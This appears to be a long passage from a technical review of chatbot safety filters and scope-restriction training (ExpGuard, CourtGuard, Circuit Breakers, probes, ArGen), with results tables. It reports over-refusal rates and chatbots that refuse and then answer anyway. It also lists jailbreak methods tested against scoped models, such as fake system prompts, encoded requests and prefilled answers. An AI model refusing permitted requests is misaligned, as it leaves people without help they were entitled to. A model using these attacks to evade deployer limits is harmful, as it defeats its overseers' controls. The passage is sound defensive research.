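The main objection to this approach is that clinical judgement cannot be reduced to rules. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the strongest evidence for this objection. Three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies using shared instructions, and their agreement was poor, between 0.09 and 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that each was consistently applying a different clinical philosophy, so averaging their scores would produce a standard that none of them held. One seemed to put safety first, another to emphasise keeping the person engaged, and the third to give more weight to culture.

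*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports much better agreement. Clinicians assessed 90 simulated conversations using a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts. The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, and a language model using the same form had an agreement of 0.81 with their consensus. The clinicians had trained together and worked for the same company, which may have made their views more alike. They gave the simulated users mixed ratings for realism.

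The two studies used different statistics, but the type of question probably explains much of the gap. Areias and colleagues found a similar pattern within one group of psychologists, whose agreement was 0.79 on whether a conversation contained risk, 0.43 on whether the chatbot had responded appropriately, and 0.30 on whether it had preserved the relationship with the user.

Lyu and colleagues' four rules mostly require things a reader can point to, such as a phone number, a referral or a dose. The clinicians agreed less on severity (kappa 0.51), which two of the rules depend on. The filter records whether a reply validates the user's emotions, but no rule uses that answer. So the objection holds for the quality of a reply but is much weaker against a minimum standard that every reply must meet.

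False reassurance lies between the two. None of the four rules forbids it, although it was the most common failure that Cheng and colleagues found. The clinicians could add a rule that a reply breaks when

$$C_5 = (\text{severity} \geq \text{moderate}) \;\land\; \text{safe outcome promised}$$

The software would need only one more fact, but the clinicians would first have to decide what counts as a promise. It is ordinary good care to tell someone having a panic attack that it will pass, but telling someone with suicidal thoughts that they will be fine could keep them from seeking help.

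## ExpGuard: a separate filter for finance, medicine and law

Lyu and colleagues' filter applies written rules, but most filters are language models trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a filter of this kind for finance, medicine and law, where a general filter can miss harm expressed in technical language. ExpGuard recognises harmful specialist requests better than earlier filters. It also leads in recognising harmful answers, but that lead depends heavily on how readily each filter blocks text.

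### From a score to a block

ExpGuard reads either the user's request alone or the request with the chatbot's answer. It also receives a list of 13 kinds of harm, such as fraud, privacy violation and unqualified professional advice. It labels each text it checks "safe" or "unsafe".

Behind the label is a score s, typically the probability that the filter gives to "unsafe". The software blocks the text when

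$$s \geq \tau$$

where τ is the threshold. Suppose a harmful answer scores 0.60 and a harmless one scores 0.55. A threshold of 0.50 blocks both and a threshold of 0.70 lets both through. Over thousands of texts the scores of harmful and harmless ones overlap, so every threshold lets some harm through, blocks some harmless text, or does both.

Checking the request can stop a problem before the chatbot writes anything, but it would miss an innocent question whose answer happens to mention a dose. Checking the answer can catch that, although the user has to wait for the check to finish. A request and its answer can also get different labels. In ExpGuard's data, a request for a way around a regulator's call monitoring is labeled unsafe, while the chatbot's refusal is labeled safe.

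### Haircuts and other technical terms

In finance, a haircut is the amount by which a lender or regulator reduces an asset's assigned value to allow for its risk. Choi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to hide large haircuts in a valuation, which could make risky assets look safer than they are. The request contains no violent or obviously criminal words, so a filter trained mostly on text where "haircut" refers to hair is unlikely to flag it.

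A filter trained to treat the financial term "haircut" as a sign of harm would wrongly block a student who asks what it means. The training data therefore need harmless questions that use the same terms as the harmful ones.

To find the terms, the researchers collected about 766,000 page titles from Wikipedia's categories on finance, healthcare and law. Software removed people, places and companies, GPT-4o selected terms that could appear in a harmful request, and three annotators voted on its selections. This produced 2,646 terms.

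GPT-4o then wrote harmful and harmless requests based on these terms and on Wikipedia's text about them. An early Mistral model, which refuses less often than newer ones, wrote answers that complied with the requests, and a Gemma model wrote refusals. Three more models, from Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, sorted every text into one of the 13 kinds of harm or marked it harmless. The researchers kept a text only if at least two of the three agreed. The final training set has 56,653 examples. Of these, 19,907 are specialist, and the rest come from real conversations and older safety datasets.

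The line between sharp practice and harm is not always clear in these data. One answer explained how to profit from price delays between currency markets. Alibaba's model labelled it as fraud, but the other two models labelled it a legitimate trading strategy and outvoted it. Yet the paper presents a request about risk-free betting across several bookmakers as harmful, partly because many betting sites forbid the practice. A bank might disagree with either label but would have to retrain ExpGuard to change it.

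### The experts and what they checked

The test set contains 2,275 requests (964 in finance, 771 in medicine and 540 in law), and 1,188 of them come with an answer. The expert annotators were three of the paper's authors, who work at a bank. They checked only the finance part, so the medical and legal labels come only from the three models' votes.

The experts agreed very closely with the models, with a kappa of 0.89 for requests and 0.98 for answers. These figures do not measure agreement among the experts. The experts saw the models' label while choosing their own, which may have influenced them.

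Choi and colleagues argue that this agreement supports the labels in medicine and law as well. But experts did not check the medical labels, which most needed it. Medicine was harder for the models to classify, and all three chose the same category for only 50% of the medical texts, compared with 76% of the finance texts.

The experts marked a request as unsafe only if it clearly asked for something illegal or for a way around the law. By that standard, a request for the dose of a common painkiller is safe. ExpGuard therefore detects harm within a field, and a hospital could not rely on it to enforce the hospital's own rule about doses.

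*LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer medical filter that comes closer to this. It receives the answer, the patient's context and a stated scope, and it checks medical safety, compliance and ethics separately. A correct dose could pass the safety check but fail the compliance check if the assistant isn't authorized to prescribe.

### Scores on specialist and general tests

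The researchers compared ExpGuard with 15 other filters using the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful texts the filter flags).

The table gives F1 as a percentage for ExpGuard and five of the others. The paper mainly compares ExpGuard with WildGuard, an open filter from the research institute Allen AI. The general scores are averages over publicly available safety benchmarks.

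| Filter | Specialist requests | Specialist answers | General requests | General answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 93.3 | 92.7 | 85.7 | 78.5 |
| WildGuard | 84.4 | 77.4 | 84.2 | 78.8 |
| Aegis-Guard, stricter version | 82.9 | 87.2 | 75.5 | 65.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.1 | 84.2 | 78.9 | 66.8 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 14.1 | 2.6 | 48.1 | 30.7 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.5 | 0.6 | 36.7 | 33.4 |

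ExpGuard's main reported gains over WildGuard are 8.9 points on specialist requests and 15.3 points on specialist answers. Aegis-Guard was a stronger rival than WildGuard on answers, and ExpGuard leads it by only 5.5 points. ExpGuard and WildGuard perform about equally on the general benchmarks.

The specialist test also favours ExpGuard, because the same process produced both its training examples and the test questions. The other filters were not trained on requests in this style. Requests written by bankers, doctors and lawyers, or taken from real use, would make a fairer test.

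When the researchers retrained ExpGuard without the specialist examples, its score on specialist requests fell from 93.3 to 85.3, close to WildGuard's. Its score on specialist answers barely changed, from 92.7 to 92.0. The specialist examples therefore explain most of ExpGuard's lead on requests but almost none of its lead on answers. This may be because an answer often states in ordinary words what the request expressed in jargon.

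A filter with a good average score can still do poorly in one field. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested 19 filters in eight fields and found that many did well in some fields and poorly in others, so a law firm learns little from a filter's score on medical text.

### Missed harm and false blocks

F1 combines two errors that cost a deployer different amounts. The next table separates them, using averages over the three fields as percentages.

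| Measure | ExpGuard | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests missed, default threshold | 10.5 | 24.7 |
| Harmless requests blocked, default threshold | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Harmful answers missed, default threshold | 10.5 | 37.1 |
| Harmless answers blocked, default threshold | 6.8 | 1.1 |
| Harmful requests caught when 1% of harmless ones are blocked | 86.2 | 67.0 |
| Harmful answers caught when 1% of harmless ones are blocked | 64.2 | 64.2 |

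On requests, ExpGuard misses less harm than WildGuard and blocks fewer harmless requests. On answers, it misses far less harm but blocks six times as many harmless answers. When the researchers adjusted both filters' thresholds to block 1% of harmless answers, the filters caught the same share of harmful ones overall, though ExpGuard caught slightly less in medicine (42.7% against 47.7%). When both blocked 5% of harmless answers, ExpGuard caught 86.6% of harmful ones overall and WildGuard caught 82.0%. A deployer already using WildGuard could therefore get much of the improvement on answers by lowering its threshold.

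Harmful answers are much rarer in real traffic than in this test. Suppose 10 of a service's 1,000 answers are harmful. At its default threshold, ExpGuard would catch about 9 of them and block 67 harmless answers. About one in eight blocked answers would then be harmful. WildGuard would catch about 6 harmful answers and block 11 harmless ones.

Which is better depends on the cost of each error. If a missed harmful answer costs C<sub>m</sub>, a false block costs C<sub>b</sub>, and s is the true probability of harm, blocking is worthwhile when sC<sub>m</sub> is at least (1 − s)C<sub>b</sub>. This gives a threshold of

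$$\tau = \frac{C_b}{C_b + C_m}$$

A hospital that considers a missed harmful answer 19 times as bad as a false block should set the threshold τ at 0.05. This calculation works only if the filter's scores are close to real probabilities. ExpGuard's scores on specialist answers were off by 3.8 percentage points on average, compared with 16.0 for WildGuard, but either filter would need recalibrating for traffic in which harm is rare.

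### Disguised requests

ExpGuard's main reported gains are on undisguised text. In a separate adversarial test, Choi and colleagues disguised 480 specialist prompts and 400 general ones with four automated methods, such as writing the request in a cipher. ExpGuard was only slightly better than WildGuard on the specialist prompts.

Some older filters flagged more requests when they were disguised. The researchers suspect that these filters missed the specialist meaning but recognised the odd form of the disguised text. If so, a plainly worded technical request would be more likely to get past them than a disguised one.

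The researchers then retrained ExpGuard with 270 disguised specialist requests, and the new version beat every other filter. However, one of the four methods in the test had also produced those 270 requests. The attacks were aimed at a small chatbot, not at the filter, so the test does not show how ExpGuard would perform against someone who studied its responses and adjusted their attacks.

### CourtGuard: arguing over a written policy

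ExpGuard took about three hours to train on four high-end chips, so most of the work in changing its rules would be preparing new examples. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) avoids that work by letting the deployer replace a policy document instead. The paper's example is a health start-up that decides to allow general wellness advice but not diagnoses.

CourtGuard checks an answer in four steps:

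1. Software divides the policy into short passages and retrieves the three most similar to the request and answer.
2. One language model argues that the answer is unsafe, and another defends it. Each speaks twice.
3. A third model, the judge, scores the breach of policy, r, and the practical danger, d, from 1 (low) to 3 (high).
4. Software adds the scores. A total r + d of up to 3 is safe, 4 is borderline, and 5 or 6 is unsafe.

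This sum works better for judging general harm than for enforcing a deployer's own limits. An assistant that names the usual dose of paracetamol clearly breaks the hospital's rule (r = 3) but creates little danger (d = 1). The total of 4 is only borderline, so to block this answer the hospital would have to block borderline answers too or ignore the danger score.

On eight sets of harmful and harmless text, CourtGuard had an average F1 of 0.86, compared with 0.84 for WildGuard. To test a change of rules, the researchers replaced the safety policy with Wikipedia's policy on vandalism. CourtGuard classified 90 of 100 edits correctly, the same as an OpenAI model trained to follow supplied policies. OpenAI's ordinary model of the same size classified 86 correctly, a difference that could be due to chance.

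The researchers also gave CourtGuard European privacy and copyright law and tested it on 33 difficult cases. A legal expert agreed with it in 93.9% of them, but agreement was more likely because the expert reviewed CourtGuard's reasoning and verdicts instead of judging the cases independently. These tests suggest that replacing the policy works, though none used a limit like the hospital's.

Each check in the debate takes five model calls, which adds delay. The second round may not be worth the added delay. On a set of human-labelled attacks, the version built on the smaller model had an F1 of 0.904 after one round and 0.900 after two.

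### A vector search for the matching rule

Katalshov, Shvetsova and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Intelligence from Governance*, use a faster method. They write each rule as a short text and convert it into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software converts the user's question in the same way and measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction. With q for the question's vector and v for a rule's, the rule applies when

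$$\frac{q \cdot v}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert} > \tau$$

Adding a rule to the index takes less than five seconds, or about ten minutes with drafting and review. The search takes 0.13 seconds on a server with a high-end chip.

In the first version, the chatbot could still work out restricted figures from what it had learned in training, even when the system found the right rule. The researchers therefore insert the matching rule into the system prompt, and the chatbot writes the refusal. This last step depends on the chatbot following an instruction, as in the systems that OffTopicEval tested.

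The main test paired 150 questions from FinanceBench, a public set of questions about company accounts, with invented rules that forbade the answers. Over three runs, 83.2% of filtered answers complied with the rules, compared with 63.7% without the filter. About one filtered answer in six still revealed something restricted. The paper names one chatbot as the unfiltered baseline but says it evaluated only a different one, so the filter may not explain the whole gain.

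The paper reports perfect detection, but every question was meant to match a rule, so the test could hardly reveal false blocks. Its appendix contradicts the perfect score by attributing 18 of 75 failures to questions that matched no rule. In another 11 failures, the chatbot first declined and then gave the figure anyway. CourtGuard could miss such answers because it skips the debate and marks an answer as safe if it contains an explicit refusal phrase.

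A second test, which did include permitted questions, used a small private set of 201 questions in Russian, with 1,000 rules. The filter caught 134 of the 136 questions it should have blocked but also flagged 62 of the 65 permitted ones (95.4%). When the threshold was raised from 0.40 to 0.55, the filter flagged about 31% of the permitted questions and still caught at least 95% of the forbidden ones. The counts for individual categories don't add up to these totals, so the figures are approximate.

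Similarity in meaning between a question and a rule is a poor guide to whether the question should be allowed. For example, "What is this medicine for?" and "How much of it should I take?" are about the same subject, and both may be close in meaning to a rule about doses. A low similarity threshold would catch both questions, while a high one could miss an unusual wording of the second.

The system also stores answers to repeated questions and does not check them against the rules again. A new rule will not affect these answers until the deployer clears them, however quickly the rule enters the index.

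### Adding a filter to a chatbot

The main argument for a filter is that it gives the deployer a second chance to stop a violation and can stay in place when the deployer changes its chatbot. Suppose the hospital's assistant names a dose in 10% of the cases where the hospital forbids it, and a filter trained on the hospital's rule misses 10.5% of those answers, the same share of harmful answers that ExpGuard misses. If the assistant and the filter fail independently, the violation rate falls to about 1%.

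The chatbot and the filter may well not fail independently, because both are language models that process the user's words, and a pretext that misleads one can mislead the other. If the filter missed half the answers that got past the chatbot's own limits, the violation rate would be 5%. Showing the filter only the answer, and not the request, would reduce this risk but remove context that the filter may need. A filter could instead measure how probable an answer is under a model trained only on the permitted field, which is the basis of the certificate that Emde and colleagues propose.

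False refusals by the assistant and the filter add up too. If the assistant already declines 8% of permitted questions and the filter blocks 6.8% of the remaining answers, about 14% of patients with a permitted question get no answer. A deployer can reduce the harm by sending blocked cases to a person, if it has enough staff to handle them.

The case for filters is weaker against persistent attackers, because filters often miss new kinds of attack, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) and other recent work find. A filter is therefore most useful for limits where catching most violations is worth the false blocks. Where a single violation could be fatal, the deployer also needs a control that the user's wording cannot affect, such as Utah's fixed drug list.

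## Training a model to stay within its scope

A filter checks the text going into or out of a chatbot without changing the chatbot itself. A deployer can instead change the chatbot's weights by training it to decline out-of-domain requests. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2026) compares several such training methods with using a system prompt alone. The trained models refused nearly all forbidden requests of the kinds in their training data. For other kinds of forbidden request, refusal rates ranged from 28% to 96%, depending on the method and the task.

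### What the models had to learn

The researchers, from IBM and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, call the task scoping. If D is the set of in-domain requests, a scoped model f should respond to a request q as follows:

$$f(q) = \begin{cases} \text{a useful answer} & \text{if } q \in D \\ \text{a refusal} & \text{if } q \notin D \end{cases}$$

Safety training teaches a model to refuse a small set of requests and answer the rest. Scoping requires the model to refuse most possible requests, because almost everything a user could ask is outside its domain.

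The requests came from public collections of language tasks with reference answers. The tasks included judging the opinion in a text (sentiment analysis), summarising articles, writing stories and working out the result of a described program. In a typical experiment, the researchers permitted one kind of task, forbade several others and trained the model on 2,048 permitted requests and 2,048 forbidden ones. They then tested it on 256 new requests of each kind, including forbidden kinds that were absent from the training data.

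The experiments used three small open models: Mistral 7B, IBM's Granite 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the detailed experiments used only Mistral.

### Prompts, examples, preferences and probes

The simplest method was a system prompt that named the permitted tasks and gave a fixed sentence for declining any other request. The researchers also used this prompt with all the other methods.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example replies. For a permitted request, the example is the reference answer, and for a forbidden one it is the fixed refusal. Training reduces the sum of two errors:

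$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + L_{\text{refusal}}$$

Each error shrinks as the model makes the example reply more probable.

Preference training gives the model two replies to each request and marks one as better. The better reply is the reference answer if the request is permitted and the refusal if it is forbidden. The researchers used direct preference optimisation, which learns from these pairs without a separate model to score the replies.

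A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. While the model processes a request, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token. The researchers averaged these lists within each layer, joined the averages, and trained a small network on the result to classify requests as permitted or forbidden. The language model's weights don't change, and it answers only if the probe accepts the request.

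### How Circuit Breakers disrupt an answer

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that changes a model's internal activity to interrupt harmful answers. Yunis and colleagues applied it to out-of-domain requests.

Let r(q) be the original model's internal representation of a request, meaning the list of numbers at certain layers, and let r′(q) be the representation after training. For permitted requests, training minimises the squared distance between the two:

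$$L_{\text{keep}} = \lVert r(q) - r'(q) \rVert^2$$

For forbidden requests, it minimises the cosine of the angle between them, down to zero:

$$L_{\text{break}} = \max\left(0, \frac{r(q) \cdot r'(q)}{\lVert r(q) \rVert \, \lVert r'(q) \rVert}\right)$$

Suppose the original representation of a forbidden request is (1, 0). If training moves it to (0.6, 0.8), the cosine between the two is 0.6, so the error is also 0.6. If training moves it to (0, 1), the two representations are at right angles and the error is zero. The later layers then receive a representation that no longer resembles the original, and the answer becomes incoherent.

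When researchers asked a model trained with Circuit Breakers for a letter to the writer's younger self, it repeated "TV" and produced little else. A user would notice such output, so a hospital would need extra software to catch it and replace it with a polite refusal.

The researchers also tried fine-tuning a model and then applying Circuit Breakers to the result.

### Results with several permitted tasks

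The fullest published numbers come from two experiments with Mistral. In one, the model was allowed to do six kinds of language task, and the forbidden examples in training were maths problems and program execution. In the other, the researchers swapped the two groups. In both, the kinds of forbidden request not seen in training were question answering and general requests, such as asking for a recipe.

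The table gives refusal rates as percentages. Quality is a score from 0 to 1 for answers to permitted requests, based on accuracy or on overlap with the reference answer.

| Permitted tasks | Method | Quality | Permitted, refused | Forbidden kinds in training, refused | New forbidden kinds, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | System prompt | 0.25 | 10 | 70 | 42 |
| Language | Fine-tuning | 0.46 | 1 | 95 | 28 |
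| Language | Preference training | 0.21 | 1 | 100 | 54 |
| Language | Circuit Breakers | 0.25 | 10 | 100 | 79 |
| Language | Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 0.46 | 7 | 100 | 54 |
| Language | Probe | – | 19 | 100 | 91 |
| Maths and programs | System prompt | 0.15 | 16 | 33 | 28 |
| Maths and programs | Fine-tuning | 0.26 | 0 | 99 | 52 |
| Maths and programs | Preference training | 0.23 | 1 | 100 | 78 |
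| Maths and programs | Circuit Breakers | 0.14 | 16 | 100 | 96 |
| Maths and programs | Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 0.27 | 26 | 100 | 64 |
| Maths and programs | Probe | – | 4 | 100 | 93 |

Several of these averages have a spread of more than 20 points, so small differences mean little.

The system prompt did badly, as it did for most open models in OffTopicEval. But when language tasks were permitted, the fine-tuned model was worse at refusing new kinds of request, answering 72% of them compared with 58% for the system prompt alone. Fine-tuning had only trained it to refuse requests for maths and programs, so it may have learned to refuse requests that look like maths rather than any request outside its permitted tasks.

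Models trained with Circuit Breakers refused far more of the new requests. They also refused as many permitted requests as models given the system prompt, because the method preserves the original model's behaviour on permitted tasks, including its mistakes. Fine-tuning corrected those mistakes and raised the quality score, though part of that gain may come from copying the style of the reference answers.

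The refusal counts are approximate. For most methods, a program searched the first 30 characters of each reply for words such as "cannot" or "sorry". For Circuit Breakers, the program also looked for repeated text, and it made one error on 90 sample replies. But a reply that begins with a refusal and then answers anyway would count as a refusal, and the finance chatbot in Katalshov and colleagues' tests sometimes replied this way.

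### Narrow and varied training data

In tests that permitted sentiment analysis and forbade up to four other kinds of task, fine-tuning worked best when the forbidden examples were varied, while Circuit Breakers worked better with a narrower set. The total number of forbidden examples stayed at 2,048, so adding a kind of task meant fewer examples of each.

If training includes only one kind of forbidden request, a model can reduce its training error by learning to recognise that kind. With several kinds, it is easier to learn what they have in common, which is that none is sentiment analysis. Circuit Breakers have more difficulty with several kinds. The researchers suggest that this is because it is hard to push the representations of many different requests away from their original directions at once.

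This finding does not hold for every case in the table. When maths and programs were permitted, the model was trained to refuse six different kinds of language task, yet it refused only 52% of new requests after fine-tuning, against 96% with Circuit Breakers. Fine-tuning was better only on permitted requests, where it produced no false refusals and a higher quality score. A deployer's choice therefore depends on whether false refusals or missed refusals would do more harm, as well as on how varied its data is.

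Combining the two methods gave mixed results. Applying Circuit Breakers after fine-tuning kept the higher quality score and raised refusals of new requests from 28% to 54% in one experiment and from 52% to 64% in the other. Circuit Breakers alone refused far more of these requests in both experiments, and in the maths experiment the combination refused 26% of permitted requests. The combination did better in some experiments with a single permitted task. The researchers say only that it often keeps the benefits of both methods.

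The methods also work for finer limits, such as permitting summaries of news but not of other texts. Fine-tuning again worked less well when the forbidden examples covered a narrow range. This suggests that the hospital's training data should include many requests just outside the model's scope, such as questions about veterinary medicines or cosmetic products, as well as unrelated requests about tax returns and poems.

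Most methods needed little data, sometimes as few as 128 examples. But *Steering to Say No* (2026) found fine-tuning on 200 examples unreliable for models that read images as well as text. In its physics tests, the fine-tuned models' refusal rates for out-of-scope questions ranged from 7.5% to 98%. A method that adjusts a model's internal activity without retraining did better in 41 of 48 settings.

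Yunis and colleagues recommend starting with fine-tuning or a probe unless varied examples are hard to get. Circuit Breakers were much harder to set up because results varied widely with small changes in the number of training steps, and the best layers to target differed between models.

A small follow-up supports the case for probes. Delcourt, Baek and colleagues tried to restrict two Llama 3.2 models to science and technology questions. Prompts either changed little or damaged performance on every subject. When they used a classifier that read the model's internal activity, the system declined nearly all questions on other subjects, so accuracy on those fell to 5% or less. Accuracy on the permitted questions also fell, by 6.5% for the larger model and 18% for the smaller one. They had trained the classifier on questions from the same subjects it later had to reject, so the result doesn't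 show how it would handle new subjects.

### Adversarial prompts against the trained models

The longer version of the scoping paper, *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024), tests the Mistral versions against a user with chat access. The researchers tried seven kinds of attack:

- a false system prompt inside the user's message
- a request in an encoded form
- an example of a forbidden request with its answer
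- a permitted exchange followed by a forbidden request
- the same two-step conversation with a false system prompt added
- a ready-made opening for the answer
- an automated attacker that rewrites the request after each failure

The system prompt and fine-tuning alone resisted attacks poorly, and preference training gave uneven results. Circuit Breakers, with or without fine-tuning first, gave the best balance between resisting attacks and answering permitted requests. The probe also resisted attacks well, but it wrongly refused more permitted requests and was less effective against the two-step conversation. The researchers write that "none of these methods are even close to perfect". The encoded requests got past every method, but the replies were usually meaningless.

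The difference may come from how each method changes the model's internal representations. Fine-tuning and preference training mainly changed how the model represents the last few tokens of its input, while Circuit Breakers changed the representation of the whole input. An attacker may find it easier to work around a change that affects only the end. The researchers did not test whether this pattern causes Circuit Breakers' greater resistance.

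Only the automated attacker was adaptive, and it was weak. It was itself a copy of Mistral 7B and had two rounds of rewriting, and the researchers could run only ten prompts for each kind of task. Even if all ten had failed, the true success rate could be as high as 28% by the Wilson formula. A patient person or a newer attacking model would probably do better.

### ArGen: turning a written policy into a reward

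Fine-tuning needs an example reply for every training request. *ArGen* (Madan, 2025) describes a way to train from a policy instead. The model writes its own answers, a scoring system rates how well each one follows the policy, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

Madan used the method to turn Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, into a medical information assistant. The policy's three principles are staying within scope, avoiding harm and being helpful. Madan drew the first two from the Indian concepts of dharma (duty) and ahimsa (non-harm), partly to show that a community can use its own values as the policy.

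With each score between 0 and 1, the reward for an answer is

$$R = P\,(0.4\,s_{\text{scope}} + 0.3\,s_{\text{safety}} + 0.3\,s_{\text{help}}) - V$$

P is the scope factor, which multiplies the whole sum. V is the severity penalty, which is 1 for a major violation, 0.5 for a minor one and 0 otherwise. Madan gives two sets of weights, but only the set shown here reproduces the published results.

The scope factor, P, comes from a table that compares the subject of the question with the subject of the answer. For a medical question, P is 1 if the answer stays on medicine or closely related matters such as health insurance, 0.3 if it strays into something loosely connected to health, and 0 if it leaves medicine entirely. For a question about health insurance, a loosely connected answer gets 0.5.

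One of Madan's example questions concerns a persistent cough and a phone plan. Suppose the model writes three answers to a question like this. The scores in the table are illustrative.

| Answer | Scope, safety, help | Weighted sum | P | V | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises on the cough and declines the phone question | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.84 | 1 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Advises on the cough and adds tips on choosing a gym | 0.5, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.29 |
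| Advises on the cough and recommends a phone plan | 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.62 | 0 | 1 | −1.00 |

Without the scope factor and the penalty, the third answer would earn 0.62 because it is safe and helpful. The model could then make up for leaving its scope by being useful, which is what a user with an off-topic question wants. Multiplying by zero when an answer is out of scope prevents this.

The training method, group relative policy optimisation, compares answers to the same question. The average reward for the three answers here is about −0.15. The first answer is 0.99 above the average, so training makes answers like it more probable. The second is 0.14 below and the third, the phone recommendation, is 0.85 below, so training discourages the third much more strongly. Madan's system generated six answers to each of about 6,000 questions. A further penalty kept the model close to an earlier version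 of itself so that training for the reward would not erode its general abilities.

Madan calls this approach "policy as code", since anyone can read the table of scope factors. But Google's Gemini determines how far an answer has strayed and gives the three scores. As with Lyu and colleagues' mental-health filter, the exact rule depends on an inexact reading of the text.

### ArGen against the untrained model

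Madan tested the model on 100 difficult medical scenarios before and after training. Gemini judged the answers, as it had during training, and so did Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not used in training.

| Measure | Untrained (Claude) | Trained (Claude) | Untrained (Gemini) | Trained (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope violations | 34% | 4% | 33% | 4% |
| Scope score | 0.564 | 0.964 | 0.506 | 0.906 |
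| Safety score | 0.772 | 0.812 | 0.755 | 0.902 |
| Helpfulness score | 0.595 | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.748 |

Both judges' scores showed a large fall in scope violations, but helpfulness fell in Claude's scores and rose in Gemini's. Claude's scores were not a fully independent check, because Madan used them on the same 100 scenarios to choose the best of 15 trained versions. That probably made little difference, since the version Madan chose as typical scored 0.783 overall, compared with 0.795 for the best.

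The comparison doesn't include the obvious alternative, a model fine-tuned on example answers and refusals. It therefore shows that training with a reward works better than no such training, but not that it works better than a simpler method.

Madan also trained a version with only Gemini's scores and no policy penalties. Its scope score was 0.4% higher than the typical version's according to Claude and 1.6% lower according to Gemini. A version with the penalties but without Gemini's rewards scored 10.8% and 17.1% lower, respectively. Madan concludes that the explicit rules are essential for keeping the model to its domain, but these results suggest that Gemini's scores were mostly responsible. The scope factor is a sensible safeguard in principle, but the experiment gives little evidence that it made a difference.

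### What 25 adversarial prompts can support

Madan then wrote 25 adversarial prompts. Six ask openly for financial, legal or technical help, six use hypothetical or role-play settings, six use a medical emergency to apply pressure, and seven disguise an off-topic request in medical slang. When asked an investment question phrased as a medical emergency, the untrained model gave a list of steps, while the trained model declined and suggested a financial adviser.

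After training, scope violations fell from 11 of 25 prompts (44%) to 4 (16%). The 95% Wilson intervals are about 27% to 63% for the untrained model and about 6% to 35% for the trained model. Severe violations fell from 9 to 3.

Both models received the same prompts, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many individual results changed. If training fixed seven violations and introduced none, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 1.6% of the time. If it fixed nine and introduced two, the chance would be 6.5%. Madan's totals fit either case. The test is reasonable evidence that training helped, but it gives very little indication of how much.

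The violation rate on off-topic requests may also be higher than 16%. The six emergency prompts are about medicine, so they are unlikely to cause scope violations. If all four violations came from the other 19 prompts, the rate on those was 21%.

A larger set of prompts would narrow the interval, but the test would still be fixed, because Madan wrote every prompt in advance as a single message.

### Whether a trained model can state its limits

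A hospital might hope to check a trained assistant by asking it what its rules are. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) tested whether this works. Agarwal trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar, which are harmless and easy for a program to find in a text.

Two versions of the model were trained to avoid five banned ingredients without ever receiving the rule in words. For the first, the original model wrote recipes for 900 dishes, software replaced each banned ingredient with a substitute, and the model was fine-tuned on the corrected recipes. The second was trained with a reward equal to the share of the five ingredients that a recipe left out.

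Agarwal then asked each model about 100 other dishes.

| Measure | Untrained | Fine-tuned | Reward-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient lists with none of the five | 4.0% | 89.7% | 91.7% |
| Banned ingredients the model named as ones it avoids, out of 5 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Answers that correctly gave a banned ingredient as part of a chef's traditional version | 93.0% | 35.7% | 13.7% |

The trained models obeyed the rule about 90% of the time, but they named fewer of the banned ingredients than a model without the rule. For most dishes, no model could have named all five banned ingredients, because the question asked only about ingredients a traditional chef would use in that dish. This lowers all three scores but doesn't explain why training reduced them.

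The last row suggests that the models had largely stopped mentioning the five ingredients in any context, including when describing what somebody else would cook. A model that has learned to suppress a word will have trouble listing it as something it avoids. The reward made this worse because it penalised the words wherever they appeared, whereas the fine-tuning examples were full recipes that retained other knowledge about cooking.

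Agarwal tried two remedies. Adding 20 examples in which the model lists its banned ingredients left the score at 0.16 and lowered compliance from 90% to 78%. A second reward encouraged the model to avoid the ingredients in its own recipes but include them when describing a chef's. The two aims conflicted, and the model ended up using the banned ingredients almost everywhere.

The models retained some access to the rule. When Agarwal asked a trained model which ingredients it would use for a particular dish, its answer correctly predicted 87.8% of the time whether each banned ingredient would appear in its recipe. Guessing from how often it avoided each ingredient would have been right 77.4% of the time. The hospital would therefore learn more by asking its assistant many specific questions than by asking it to list its rules.

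The study covers one model, one harmless subject and no adversarial prompts. Agarwal did not test keeping the rule in the system prompt as well, which a hospital would normally do. Still, the loss of knowledge suggests that an assistant rewarded for never writing a dose might also fail to repeat the one on a patient's own prescription label, even if the hospital wanted it to.

### Untested requests and changing rules

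Training improves a model's average behaviour on the examples it receives, but it doesn't check how the model handles requests missing from those examples. With most of Yunis and colleagues' methods, models refused 100% of the forbidden kinds of request used in training, to the nearest percentage point, but let through between 4% and 46% of forbidden requests of new kinds. Training on more varied examples can lower that figure, but it cannot show that a model will refuse every forbidden request.

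Madan proves that an answer with a scope factor of zero can never earn a positive reward, because the weighted sum disappears and only the penalty remains. Training therefore never directly encourages such answers, but this doesn't guarantee that the model stops producing them. In the 100 scenarios, the model still broke its scope 4% of the time.

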